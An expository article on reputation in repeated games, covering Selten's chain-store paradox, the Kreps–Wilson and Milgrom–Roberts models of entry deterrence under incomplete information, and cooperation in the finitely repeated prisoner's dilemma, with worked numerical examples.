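# Reputation in repeated games: entry deterrence, collective reputations and what a track record shows

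## The chain-store game and the puzzle it poses

In everyday speech, a reputation links what a person or firm has done with what others expect it to do next. People return to a restaurant that has served them well, and they trust an old firm's guarantee more than a new one's. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, try to derive this link rather than assume it. They ask when an observer has good reason to expect past behaviour to continue, and when it makes sense for a player to give up something today to shape that expectation.

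Much of the modern theory of reputation goes back to the question of whether a firm can profit from a price war. When a new rival opens in one town, a firm with shops in many towns may cut its prices there so far that both lose money. The economist F. M. Scherer thought this could still be profitable, because would-be rivals in other towns would see it and stay away. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) quotes his argument and then reports a problem with it, which comes from Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). Selten described a simple game in which the argument ought to work but, on the usual assumptions about rational players, does not.

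In Selten's game, one monopolist, the chain store, has a branch in each of N towns, and each town has one possible entrant. The entrants decide in turn, one per period, whether to stay out or open a competing shop. If an entrant opens a shop, the monopolist either accepts it or fights it with a price war. Every entrant sees all earlier moves. The monopolist is a long-lived player, present in every period and interested in its total payoff over all the towns. The entrants are short-lived players, who act once and care only about their payoff in that period. The table gives the payoffs in one town, first in Kreps and Wilson's notation and then in Selten's original numbers.

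| What happens in the town | Entrant | Monopolist | Selten's numbers (entrant, monopolist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | 1, 5 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist accepts | b | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0, 0 |

Kreps and Wilson assume that b is between 0 and 1, so an entrant makes money if the monopolist accepts entry and loses money if the monopolist fights. They also assume that a is greater than 1, so the monopolist gains more from keeping one rival out than it loses in a price war. Selten's payoffs, once rescaled, give the same game with a = 3/2 and b = 1/2.

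### Working back from the last town

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts with the last town. Suppose N = 20 and nineteen towns have had their turn. If the last entrant opens a shop, the monopolist gets 0 by accepting and −1 by fighting. It has no later rival to deter, so it accepts. The entrant can work this out, so it expects b from entering and 0 from staying out, and it enters. What happened in the first nineteen towns does not affect either calculation.

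In the nineteenth town, a price war would cost the monopolist 1 and could only benefit it by deterring the twentieth entrant. But the twentieth entrant will enter whatever happened in town nineteen. So the monopolist accepts entry there too, and the nineteenth entrant, foreseeing this, enters. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All twenty rivals enter and the monopolist never fights. With Selten's numbers, it earns 40 in total, compared with the 100 it would have earned if everyone had stayed out. The same argument holds if more towns are added.

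Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, shows that the same reasoning rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When both players know which round is the last, they betray each other in every round.

The induction requires a lot of shared knowledge. The first entrant must know the monopolist's payoffs, and must also be sure that the monopolist expects the second entrant to reason correctly about the third, and so on. Trockel (1986) points out in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that when everyone knows everyone's payoffs, the entrants have nothing to learn from a price war. The monopolist cannot gain a reputation as a predator by nature, because the entrants already know that it is not one.

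### Why the threat to fight is empty

Suppose the monopolist announces that it will fight every entrant, and every potential entrant believes it. Each stays out, because entering would bring it b − 1, which is less than the 0 it gets by staying out. The monopolist then collects a in every town without having to fight, and could not do better with another plan. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's plan is a best reply to the others'.

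If an entrant opens a shop anyway, the monopolist gets 0 by accepting it and −1 by fighting, whatever it announced earlier, so it will accept. The threat to fight can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. In this equilibrium nobody enters, so the monopolist never has to carry out the threat.

Selten had introduced a stricter standard, subgame perfection, in 1965. It requires every player's plan to be the best one available from each point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out the empty threat. In the chain-store game it leaves only one outcome, in which a competitor enters in every town and the chain store accepts it each time.

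The monopolist cannot bind itself to fight. If it could sign a contract that made it pay more than 1 each time it accepted a rival, fighting would cost it less than accepting, and its threat to fight would be credible. Reputation matters in the theory largely as a possible substitute for such a contract.

### Selten's doubts about his own result

Selten accepted the logic of the induction but did not think that sensible people would act on it. He wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and plausible behaviour, which is the paradox of his title. He also warned against reading the story as a model of a real market. He used it as a convenient way to present a game in which well-informed players could not be expected to follow a clear theoretical recommendation.

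A case that Trockel works through shows why the recommendation is hard to accept. Seven entrants follow backward induction and enter, and the monopolist fights each of them with a price war. By the same reasoning the eighth should enter, since the monopolist has no reason to fight now, but it had no reason to fight the first seven either. If the eighth through sixteenth entrants all stay out, the monopolist earns nine times 5, or 45, in those towns alone, more than the 40 it would have earned by accepting everyone. On that reckoning, the early price wars paid off and the eighth entrant was right to be careful. To get this outcome, though, Trockel had to change the order of moves in Selten's game, so that the monopolist settles its response to each entrant before learning whether that entrant will come.

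Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, illustrated the difficulty with a much smaller game. You can take a sure sum of money or leave the decision to an anonymous stranger, who chooses between nothing for either of you and a million dollars for you and one dollar for himself. A stranger who prefers a dollar to nothing will choose the million for you, so you should turn down any sure sum below a million. Rosenthal reports that the people he asked always settled for less, even when he told them the stranger was very sensible. He asked them informally and did not run an experiment, but their answers suggest that few people would stake a fortune on somebody else's rationality. The first entrant in the chain-store game has to rely on a series of other people's choices.

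Rosenthal concluded that a player should assign a probability to each later choice, as one would to the weather, because others may make mistakes, not bother to think the game through, or have a different idea of what is rational. Small doubts about later choices can grow as the calculation moves back from the last town, until many of the early entrants prefer to stay out. He sketched this argument for the chain-store game but did not work out the numbers.

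Selten looked for an explanation of the paradox in the limits of human reasoning. He proposed a theory in which people decide on three levels, so someone may see the rational solution and still not act on it. Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and attributed the paradox to the assumption that entrants know the monopolist's payoffs for certain. Most later theory of reputation takes their approach.

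### Types, beliefs and patience

A player's type is the private characteristic that governs how it behaves, either its payoffs or a fixed habit. One type of monopolist has the payoffs in the table and prefers accepting a rival to fighting. Another might prefer to fight because it has very low costs or an owner who enjoys price wars. Kreps and Wilson call the first weak and the second strong. The weak monopolist is a normal type, meaning that it weighs present gain against future loss. A commitment type follows one fixed rule whatever the consequences, like a manager who fights every newcomer on principle. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that the line between payoffs and habits is not sharp, because a player whose payoffs always favour the same action behaves exactly like one with a fixed rule.

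The entrants cannot see the type, so they hold beliefs about it. The prior, written p₀, is the probability they give to a type before they see any behaviour, and the posterior is the probability they give to it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose that a strong monopolist always fights and that a weak one fights with probability q. After one price war the probability that the monopolist is strong becomes

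p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)q).

With p₀ = 1/10 and q = 1/3, this is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. If q stays the same, a second price war raises the figure to 1/2 and a third to 3/4. A single acceptance reduces it to zero, because only a weak monopolist ever accepts. A price war raises the belief less when weak monopolists are more likely to fight, and if they were certain to fight (q = 1), it would leave the belief unchanged.

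The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and a payoff of 10 in two years counts as 8.1. Kreps and Wilson first assume that the monopolist adds up its payoffs, which amounts to δ = 1.

Once players have beliefs about types, subgame perfection no longer rules out enough, so Kreps and Wilson use a stronger requirement, sequential equilibrium, which covers both strategies and beliefs. Every choice must be optimal given the beliefs of the player who makes it, even at points that play never reaches, and those beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. An entrant who stays out, for instance, must think a fight is likely enough to make staying out worthwhile, and that belief must be consistent with how each type of monopolist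 plays. Bayes' rule gives no answer when something happens that the strategies gave zero probability. If both types were certain to fight and the monopolist accepts entry, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the theorist has to specify what the entrants then believe.

Observers can also face two kinds of uncertainty. Incomplete information is uncertainty about another player's type. For example, the entrants see every price war but do not know whether the monopolist likes fighting. Under imperfect monitoring, others see only a noisy signal of what a player did. Rivals might notice low prices in a town but be unable to tell whether the cause is a deliberate price war or a fall in wholesale costs. A model can include either or both.

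### Two meanings of reputation

Economists use the word reputation for two different things, and the chain store can illustrate both. If there is no last town and new towns keep appearing forever, backward induction has no final period to start from. Assume also that everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs, and that entrants stay out as long as the monopolist has never accepted a rival but all enter once it has. If an entrant comes in anyway, fighting costs the monopolist 1 now and preserves a payoff of a in every later period, worth δa/(1 − δ) today. Accepting brings 0 now and in every later period. Fighting is therefore worthwhile whenever δ is at least 1/(1 + a), which is 0.4 with Selten's numbers. The threat to fight is then credible, and the monopolist can naturally be said to maintain a reputation for toughness that a single acceptance would destroy.

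Here reputation is a name for an equilibrium in which deviations bring punishment. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach and remark that the notion "adds nothing to the formal analysis". With the same payoffs and the same patience, there is another equilibrium in which every rival enters and the monopolist accepts them all. Calling the first equilibrium a reputation gives no reason to expect it over the second. More generally, the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour in some equilibrium, so Rasmussen concludes that it is "meaningless" to claim that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium. The calculation shows that a monopolist can sustain toughness only if δ is at least 0.4, but it does not show when to expect toughness.

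In this approach, entrants also learn nothing about the monopolist from its past conduct. They expect it to fight because the equilibrium prescribes fighting, and even after a hundred price wars the game ahead is identical to the game at the start.

In its other meaning, the main subject from here on, a reputation is what others believe about a player's type, given the past behaviour they have seen. That observed behaviour is the player's track record. The same track record can produce different reputations, depending on the prior. With q at 1/3, three price wars raise a prior of 1/10 to 3/4, but a prior of 1/100 only to about 1/5. Within this approach, Mailath and Samuelson speak of reputation effects only where the updating of beliefs restricts payoffs or behaviour in ways that the game without hidden types does not. The theory can therefore make predictions where the folk theorem leaves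 the outcome open. Selten's game is the special case in which the prior on a strong monopolist is exactly zero, so no number of price wars can raise it. Kreps and Wilson found that any positive prior, however small, restores deterrence if there are enough towns.

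## How a small doubt about the monopolist deters entry

Suppose the entrants in Selten's game are almost, but not quite, sure that the monopolist would rather accept a rival than fight it. Kreps and Wilson built their model on this one change. The monopolist is strong with prior probability p₀. A strong monopolist gets 0 from a price war and −1 from accepting a rival, the reverse of the weak monopolist's payoffs. Both types earn *a* in a town where the entrant stays out. The rest of the game is as before, and for now there is no discounting. As long as everyone knows the entrants' payoffs, it makes no difference whether N rivals get one chance each or a single rival gets N chances.

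Kreps and Wilson number the towns backward, so entrant N moves first and entrant 1 moves last. In town n there are n towns left to play, including that one. The current belief, p, is the next entrant's probability that the monopolist is strong, and it starts at p₀.

An entrant earns b if the monopolist accepts its entry and b − 1 if the monopolist responds with a price war, so its expected payoff from entering is b minus the probability of a price war. It enters when that probability is below b and stays out when it is above b. If b = 1/2, for example, the entrant stays out when a price war is more likely than not.

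### Solving the game from the last town

In town 1 the monopolist has nobody left to deter, so a weak monopolist accepts its rival and only a strong one fights. The probability of a price war is therefore p, and entrant 1 enters if p is below b and stays out if p is above b.

In town 2, the weak monopolist loses 1 by fighting a price war and gains *a* if entrant 1 then stays out. Suppose *p* is above *b*. If both types fight, a price war leaves the belief *p* unchanged, so entrant 1 stays out. Since *a* is greater than 1, the weak monopolist gains more than it loses and therefore fights for certain.

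When p is below b, the weak monopolist must fight with some probability between 0 and 1. If it were certain to fight, entrant 1 would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway, so the fight would be a waste of money. If it were certain to accept, a price war would convince entrant 1 that the monopolist was strong and keep it out, so a weak monopolist would do better to fight. The weak monopolist is willing to randomise only if fighting and accepting have the same expected payoff. For that, a price war has to raise entrant 1's belief that the monopolist is strong to exactly b, where entrant 1 is indifferent between entering and staying out. If entrant 1 then stays out with probability 1/a, the weak monopolist loses 1 in the price war and expects to gain a × 1/a = 1 in return.

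The same reasoning works in earlier towns, except that the belief a price war must reach gets lower. In town n it is bⁿ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, the probability q with which the weak monopolist fights then has to satisfy

p / (p + (1 − p)q) = bⁿ⁻¹.

The denominator on the left is the total probability of a price war, from either type, and the equation makes it equal to p/bⁿ⁻¹. Solving for q gives

q = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).

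Entrant n comes in if the total probability of a price war, p/bⁿ⁻¹, is below b, or equivalently if p is below bⁿ. So a cutoff of b for entrant 1 leads to cutoffs of b² for entrant 2, b³ for entrant 3, and so on. Since b is less than 1, the cutoff shrinks with each additional future town, and a smaller doubt is enough to keep a rival out. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, find the same link in a more general version of the game, where each entrant's cutoff is a fixed fraction of the belief at which a weak monopolist starts to fight for certain.

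The full equilibrium is as follows.

- Entrant n stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below bⁿ. If p is exactly bⁿ, it stays out with probability 1/a. (The choice of entrant N at an exact tie does not matter.)
- The strong monopolist always fights.
- The weak monopolist accepts in town 1. In any earlier town n, it fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise fights with the probability q given above.
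- If nobody enters, the belief stays the same. A price war in town n raises it to bⁿ⁻¹ if it was positive but lower than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A single acceptance reduces it to zero, and it never recovers.

### Why each player keeps to its plan

These plans have to pass the test of sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed.

An entrant stays out if the probability of a price war is above b. When beliefs are between bⁿ and bⁿ⁻¹, a weak monopolist might accept entrant n, but the total probability of a price war is still above b, so the entrant stays out. A strong monopolist has no reason to stop fighting, because fighting is better for it in the current town and accepting would only bring in more rivals later.

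If the weak monopolist accepts, it earns 0 now and 0 in every later town, because all the remaining rivals enter. If it fights, it loses 1 now. When p is above bⁿ⁻¹, the later towns are worth more than 1 to it, so it fights. When p is positive but below bⁿ⁻¹, a price war raises the belief to bⁿ⁻¹. The later towns are then worth exactly 1, because the next entrant stays out with probability 1/a, which is worth 1 on average, and after that the belief is too low to deter anyone else. Fighting and accepting therefore give the same payoff, so the weak monopolist is willing to randomise.

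The equilibrium depends heavily on the rule that accepting one entry destroys the monopolist's reputation. Where the weak monopolist randomises, this follows from Bayes' rule, since only a weak monopolist ever accepts. In the early towns, where both types are supposed to fight, Bayes' rule does not determine what entrants would believe after an acceptance, so Kreps and Wilson assume they would treat it as proof of weakness. They admit that they "loaded the deck" by making reputation so easy to destroy, and remark that its power "seems to be positively related to its fragility". A weak monopolist has a strong incentive to fight because a single acceptance would end its reputation.

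The result also holds under a less severe rule. With b = 1/2 and a belief of 1/10, an early acceptance only has to push the belief below 1/16. One more rival would then enter later, and losing that town would cost the weak monopolist more than the price war it avoided. If the belief stayed above 1/16, the weak monopolist would do better to accept, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

### A one-in-ten chance of a strong monopolist

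Kreps and Wilson illustrate the equilibrium with p₀ = 1/10 and b = 1/2. The table shows the game through to the last town, assuming the monopolist fights every rival that enters.

| Town | Belief that the monopolist is strong | Entrant's cutoff | Chance that a weak monopolist would fight | Total chance of a price war | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and all earlier towns | 1/10 | 1/32 or less | 1 | 1 | stays out |
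| 4 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 7/9 | 4/5 | stays out |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 2/5 | enters |
| 2, if entrant 3 met a price war | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | either |
| 1, if entrants 3 and 2 both met price wars | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | either |

Up to and including town 5, even a weak monopolist would certainly fight, so nobody enters. In town 4 a weak monopolist might give in, but a price war is still four times as likely as the monopolist accepting entry, so entrant 4 also stays out.

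Entrant 3 is the first to come in. It expects a price war with probability 2/5, so it makes 1/2 − 2/5 = 1/10 on average. A strong monopolist fights it, while a weak one accepts it with probability 2/3 and so reveals that it is weak. After that, entrants 2 and 1 both enter and the monopolist accepts them. If it fought entrant 2 instead, entrant 1 would enter anyway.

The weak monopolist fights entrant 3 with probability 1/3, and a fight raises the belief that the monopolist is strong from 1/10 to 1/4. Entrant 2 is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and with Selten's payoffs, where a = 3/2, it stays out with probability 2/3. If it stays out, entrant 1 learns nothing about the monopolist and the belief remains at 1/4. Entrant 1 enters because this is below its cutoff of 1/2. A weak monopolist then accepts the entry, and a strong one fights.

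If entrant 2 comes in instead, a weak monopolist again fights with probability 1/3. Another price war raises the belief to 1/2, which leaves entrant 1 indifferent, and it too stays out with probability 2/3. If entrant 1 enters, the weak monopolist accepts it because there are no later entrants to deter.

Over these last three towns, the weak monopolist does as well on average as it would by accepting every entrant. Its best result is a gain of 1/2, when one price war keeps entrant 2 out. Its worst is a loss of 2, when it fights two price wars and entrant 1 still enters.

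With Selten's original payoffs and twenty towns, the doubt raises a weak monopolist's total payoff to 91, from the 40 it would earn if the entrants knew it was weak. Seventeen entrants stay out, and the monopolist earns 5 in each of their towns. In the last three towns it earns an average of 2 each.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance

With p₀ = 1/1000 and b = 1/2, the belief is still above the cutoff in town 10, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1024. While more than ten towns remain, a weak monopolist would be certain to fight, so every entrant stays out. In town 10 it might accept entry, but the total chance of a price war is 51.2%, just enough to keep entrant 10 out. Entrant 9 is the first to enter. So in a game with a thousand towns, 991 entrants stay out, although each is 99.9% sure that the monopolist would lose money by fighting.

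The number of final towns where a rival might enter depends on the prior and on b. The examples below apply the cutoff rule.

| Prior p₀ | b = 1/4 | b = 1/2 | b = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 1/100 | 3 | 6 | 43 |
| 1/1000 | 4 | 9 | 65 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 9 | 19 | 131 |

When b is 1/2, a prior a thousand times smaller adds only ten to the number of remaining towns needed to deter entry. A high b matters more, because an entrant with b = 9/10 gains 9/10 if the monopolist accepts it and loses only 1/10 in a price war, so deterring it takes many more remaining towns. The monopolist's gain from deterrence, a, does not affect these numbers as long as it is above 1.

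*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) states that, for any positive prior, entrants stay out until a fixed number of periods remain, however long the game is. As the number of towns grows, the weak monopolist's average payoff per town approaches *a*, the most it could get.

Kreps and Wilson also give an argument for this limit without solving the whole game. An entrant comes in only if it puts the probability of a price war at b or less. After a price war, the new belief is the old belief p divided by that probability, so it is at least p/b. With b = 1/2, every price war that follows a deliberate entry at least doubles the belief. Ten doublings from 1/1000 would take the belief above 1, which is impossible, so there can be at most nine such price wars. A weak monopolist with hundreds of towns ahead of it could fight all nine and still gain much more than it lost. The early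 entrants can work this out, so they stay out.

### What a price war reveals

In the one-in-ten example with twenty towns, there is no price war in the first seventeen because nobody enters. Wolitzky points out that the monopolist's reputation stays at its initial level throughout this phase. Entrant 4, deciding after sixteen towns in which nobody entered, has the same belief about the monopolist as entrant 20, who decided first. It has no past fights to go on, and stays out because of what it expects the monopolist to do if it enters.

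Suppose that some of the early entrants come in by mistake, and the monopolist fights ten of them in towns 15 to 6. Entrants still put the probability that it enjoys price wars at 1/10, because a weak monopolist with that many towns ahead would also have fought all ten. The record becomes informative only when a weak monopolist might have acted differently. In this example, entrants learn more from one price war in town 3 than from the ten earlier ones, because a weak monopolist would have given in there two times out of three.

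This also means that confidence about how a player will act can be quite separate from confidence about its type. Entrant 15 is certain that it would meet a price war and 90% sure that the monopolist would dislike fighting it. Entrant 3 has the same belief about the type and perhaps ten price wars to look back on, yet it thinks the monopolist is more likely to accept entry. The monopolist's record is no worse by then, but the monopolist has less to gain from maintaining it.

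A period without entry preserves the monopolist's reputation only if the entrants have no other source of information. Dilmé and Kolb add a public signal about the monopolist's type at the end of every period, whatever the players did. Leaked accounts that hint at the monopolist's real costs would be one such signal. The signals tend to lower a weak monopolist's reputation even when nobody enters, so it has less reason to pay for a price war. If the signals are informative enough and fighting is costly enough, an entrant with a low enough prior will enter at the start, however long the game is and however patient the monopolist is.

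### Whether other equilibria are possible

A prediction from an equilibrium is less useful if the same game has other equilibria with different outcomes. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that their game has other equilibria, but most are easy to set aside. One is a Nash equilibrium that rests on the same empty threat as in Selten's game. Some sequential equilibria differ only in what the entrants would believe after moves that never happen. And if the prior equals bⁿ for some town n, entrant n is indifferent and may enter with any probability.

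A less trivial alternative equilibrium arises with two towns, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3 that the monopolist is strong. In the equilibrium above, both entrants stay out, as one would expect given that prior. In the alternative, which is also a sequential equilibrium, entrant 2 enters and both types of monopolist accept the entry. Entrant 1 then stays out if it saw an acceptance and enters if it saw a price war.

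The beliefs behind this satisfy Bayes' rule, although they seem backward. Both types accept entrant 2, so entrant 1 learns nothing from an acceptance and its belief stays at 2/3, which is high enough to keep it out. A price war in town 2 has probability zero, so Bayes' rule allows entrant 1 to hold any belief after one, including the 1/4 assumed here. Even a strong monopolist then prefers to accept, because accepting gives it −1 in town 2 and a in town 1, while fighting would give it 0 in both.

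Kreps and Wilson reject this equilibrium because entrant 1 would see an unexpected price war and conclude that the monopolist was less likely to enjoy fighting. An unexpected fight seems at least as likely to come from the strong type as from the weak type. They therefore require beliefs to be "plausible". If two histories differ only in that the monopolist fought in some towns in one and accepted entry in those towns in the other, entrants must think the monopolist at least as likely to be strong after the history with more fighting.

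Kreps and Wilson find that every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs leads to the play described above, leaving aside priors that exactly equal bⁿ. The condition on beliefs ensures that the strong monopolist always fights, so a monopolist that accepts entry proves it is weak and earns nothing from then on. The rest follows by working back from the last town.

The condition is mild in this setting, but rationality alone does not imply it. Without it, a monopolist that is probably strong could still face entry. Dilmé and Kolb do not need the condition because they replace the strong monopolist with a tough commitment type, which fights by assumption. An entrant who sees an acceptance therefore knows that it came from the normal type.

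Trockel had a different reservation, which was that a model with doubts about the payoffs does not explain how sensible people should behave in Selten's game, where everyone knows them. He thought that incomplete information was often the more realistic assumption, and that people who model real markets need not worry about the chain-store paradox. On this view, Kreps and Wilson showed how fragile Selten's result is but did not solve the original puzzle.

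### When the monopolist is impatient

A price war costs the monopolist money now and pays off only later, so deterrence also depends on the discount factor, δ. If a price war will keep out just the next rival, the weak monopolist gives up 1 today for a gain worth δa today, which is worthwhile if δ is above 1/a. In that range, Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium as before, except that indifferent entrants stay out with probability 1/(δa) instead of 1/a. This probability is higher because the weak monopolist needs a better chance of success to make up for the delay.

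If δ is below 1/a, which is 2/3 with Selten's payoffs, keeping out one rival no longer justifies a price war, but keeping out several might. At δ = 1/2, keeping out the next rival is worth 0.75 today and keeping out the one after it is worth 0.375, so a price war that deters both is worth 1.125 and costs 1. Entrants therefore still stay out when enough towns remain, but play near the end is more complicated and depends on what happened in the last few towns as well as on the current belief.

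If δ is below 1/(a + 1), even an endless series of deterred rivals would not repay the cost of one price war. This threshold, 0.4 with Selten's numbers, is the same as in the endless game where everyone knew the payoffs. Below it, the weak monopolist accepts the first rival that enters, however many towns are left, and entrants stay out only if p is above b.

A price war reveals far more when a weak monopolist would be impatient. With a prior of 1/10 and b = 1/2, the first rival enters. If the monopolist fights, it must be strong, because a weak monopolist this impatient would never fight. Rivals' belief that it is strong jumps from 1/10 to 1, and all later rivals stay out. If a weak monopolist were patient, the same price war would leave the belief at 1/10.

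## Which doubts are enough, and which changes undo the result

The entrants in Kreps and Wilson's game suspect that the monopolist might like price wars. An entrant would not suspect this if it had seen the monopolist's accounts and knew that the monopolist loses money in every price war. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion paper in the same journal issue, showed that deterrence can survive even when entrants know this.

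### A monopolist that may not be calculating

In Milgrom and Roberts' model, an ordinary monopolist always does worse in a town by fighting the entrant than by accepting it. The entrants don't doubt this, but they are unsure whether the monopolist is weighing its options at all. They think there is a small chance that it automatically fights every entrant, and a small chance that it automatically accepts every entrant. A monopolist of either kind is called a commitment type.

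Ordinary monopolists also differ in how much a price war costs them, and entrants differ in how much they could earn elsewhere. Each firm knows only its own figure. Some entrants may have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were certain of a price war.

In equilibrium, each town has a cutoff for the cost of a price war. An ordinary monopolist that has fought every entrant so far fights again if its cost is below the cutoff, and otherwise accepts entry. The cutoff is higher when more towns remain, so any monopolist that would fight late would also fight early. In the last town, no ordinary monopolist fights. A single acceptance proves that the monopolist is not an automatic fighter, so from then on Selten's backward induction applies and every entrant comes in.

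How much an ordinary monopolist will pay for its reputation depends on how often it can use it. Count its gain from a town without entry as 1, and let s be the share of entrants who would come in even against a certain price war. When many towns remain, the monopolist fights if a price war costs it less than

δ(1 − s) / (1 − δ(1 − s)).

With δ = 0.9 and no entrants who would come in regardless, this limit is 9, so the monopolist would give up the gains from almost nine towns to win one price war. If one entrant in five would come in regardless, the limit drops to about 2.6, because the reputation then deters entry in fewer towns and the monopolist has to fight more often to keep it.

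Unlike Kreps and Wilson's model, this one produces some price wars early in the game, because determined entrants come in whatever they expect, and an early entrant with little to lose may take the chance that the monopolist is the type that always accepts entry. The model also has only one sequential equilibrium, without the extra condition on beliefs that Kreps and Wilson needed, because an automatic fighter never accepts entry.

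Even a tiny doubt about whether the monopolist is ordinary can be enough to deter entry. Suppose every entrant could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would make from unopposed entry. If an automatic fighter is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary monopolist, at most four entrants will ever challenge a monopolist that always fights, however many towns there are. The limit is nine if an automatic fighter is a million times less likely, and fourteen if it is a billion times less likely.

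### When every entrant knows the truth

Milgrom and Roberts also showed that deterrence can work even when every entrant knows that the monopolist is weak. Selten's argument doesn't cover this case because it requires the weakness to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Their example has two towns and three equally likely states of the world.

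| State | Monopolist | What the monopolist knows | What the first entrant knows | What the second entrant knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always fights | the state is A | the state is A | the state is A or B |
| B | ordinary | the state is B or C | the state is B | the state is A or B |
| C | ordinary | the state is B or C | the state is C | the state is C |

An ordinary monopolist gets 1 if an entrant stays out, 0 if it accepts the entrant and −0.2 if it fights a price war. An entrant gets 0.8 if it stays out, 1 if the monopolist accepts it and 0 if the monopolist fights.

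If the true state is C, both entrants know that the monopolist is ordinary and would lose by fighting. But the monopolist cannot tell C from B, so it does not know whether the second entrant knows that the monopolist is ordinary.

If the first entrant comes in and the monopolist accepts, the second entrant knows in either state that entry is safe, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights, it loses 0.2. In state C the fight does not deter the second entrant, which already knows the truth. In state B the second entrant would have seen the same fight from an automatic fighter, so it still thinks A and B equally likely. It expects 0.5 on average from entering and 0.8 from staying out, so it stays out and the monopolist gains 1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.8 in state B and −0.2 in state C, an average of 0.3, so the monopolist fights.

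The first entrant can work all this out, so it doesn't enter. It knows that the monopolist is weak, and the monopolist knows that it knows, but the monopolist's uncertainty about someone else still deters the entrant.

### Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a last round

The same device can sustain cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction leads both players to defect from the start. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) adds a small chance that one player, Row, follows tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

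Suppose two players, Row and Column, each get 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −1. Column thinks there is a 1/10 chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player rather than a normal one.

- If it defects after Column has cooperated, it proves that it is not a tit-for-tat player. Both players will defect from then on, so Row gets at most 1.5 now and nothing afterwards.
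- If it plays tit-for-tat, Column goes on thinking that it may be a tit-for-tat player. Column could then cooperate until Row defects, and defect ever after. With n rounds left, this would bring Column at least n/10 − 1 on average, because it earns n against a real tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 against a normal one. Column's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well.
- Under tit-for-tat the two players' totals never differ by more than 2.5, so Row also does well when Column does. After allowing for the worst cases, Kreps and colleagues' bounds give Row at least n/10 − 5.7 from cooperating now.

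This is more than 1.5 whenever n is above 72. So in a game of a thousand rounds, a normal Row copies tit-for-tat for at least the first 928, and in a game of a million rounds, it stops only in the last 72. The bound is loose, so cooperation may last much longer. Column might defect now and then, but Kreps and colleagues show that the total number of rounds with any defection also has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game.

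Not every doubt has this effect. Suppose Column might have unusual payoffs and prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, while everyone knows that Row's payoffs are ordinary. Row will defect in the last round, so even an unusual Column will defect then to protect itself, and cooperation unravels as before. With the same doubt about both players, cooperation until near the end becomes possible, but so does defection throughout, because each player cooperates only if it expects the other to. Tit-for-tat has a stronger effect because it rewards Column for cooperating whatever Column believes about Row's motives.

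Doubt about what the other player knows can also sustain cooperation. Suppose Row is a normal player and Column knows it, but Row thinks Column may not know. Row plays tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column. Column is not fooled, but it earns more by playing along than by ending the cooperation, so it cooperates.

Suppose Row has learned that Column knows Row's true type, but Column is not sure that Row has learned this. Column reasons that Row may still be hoping to fool it, and will keep cooperating as long as Column seems fooled, so Column cooperates. Row knows that Column is pretending, but Row also does better by keeping up its own pretence. Kreps and colleagues extend this chain of who knows what to any length. Cooperation breaks down only when Row's true type becomes common knowledge.

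*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reports that cooperation is also possible without any doubt about the players, if there is a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

### When the entrant has a reputation too

So far only one side has had a hidden type. Kreps and Wilson also studied a monopolist that faces the same entrant repeatedly and is unsure about the entrant's payoffs. A strong entrant profits from entering even if the monopolist starts a price war, so it always enters. A weak entrant has the usual payoffs and would rather stay out than face a price war.

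Either side can now reveal that it is weak. The entrant does so if it ever stays out, and it then stays out almost until the end. The monopolist does so if it ever accepts entry, and the entrant then comes in every time. A weak monopolist and a weak entrant may therefore both keep losing money while each waits for the other to give in, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

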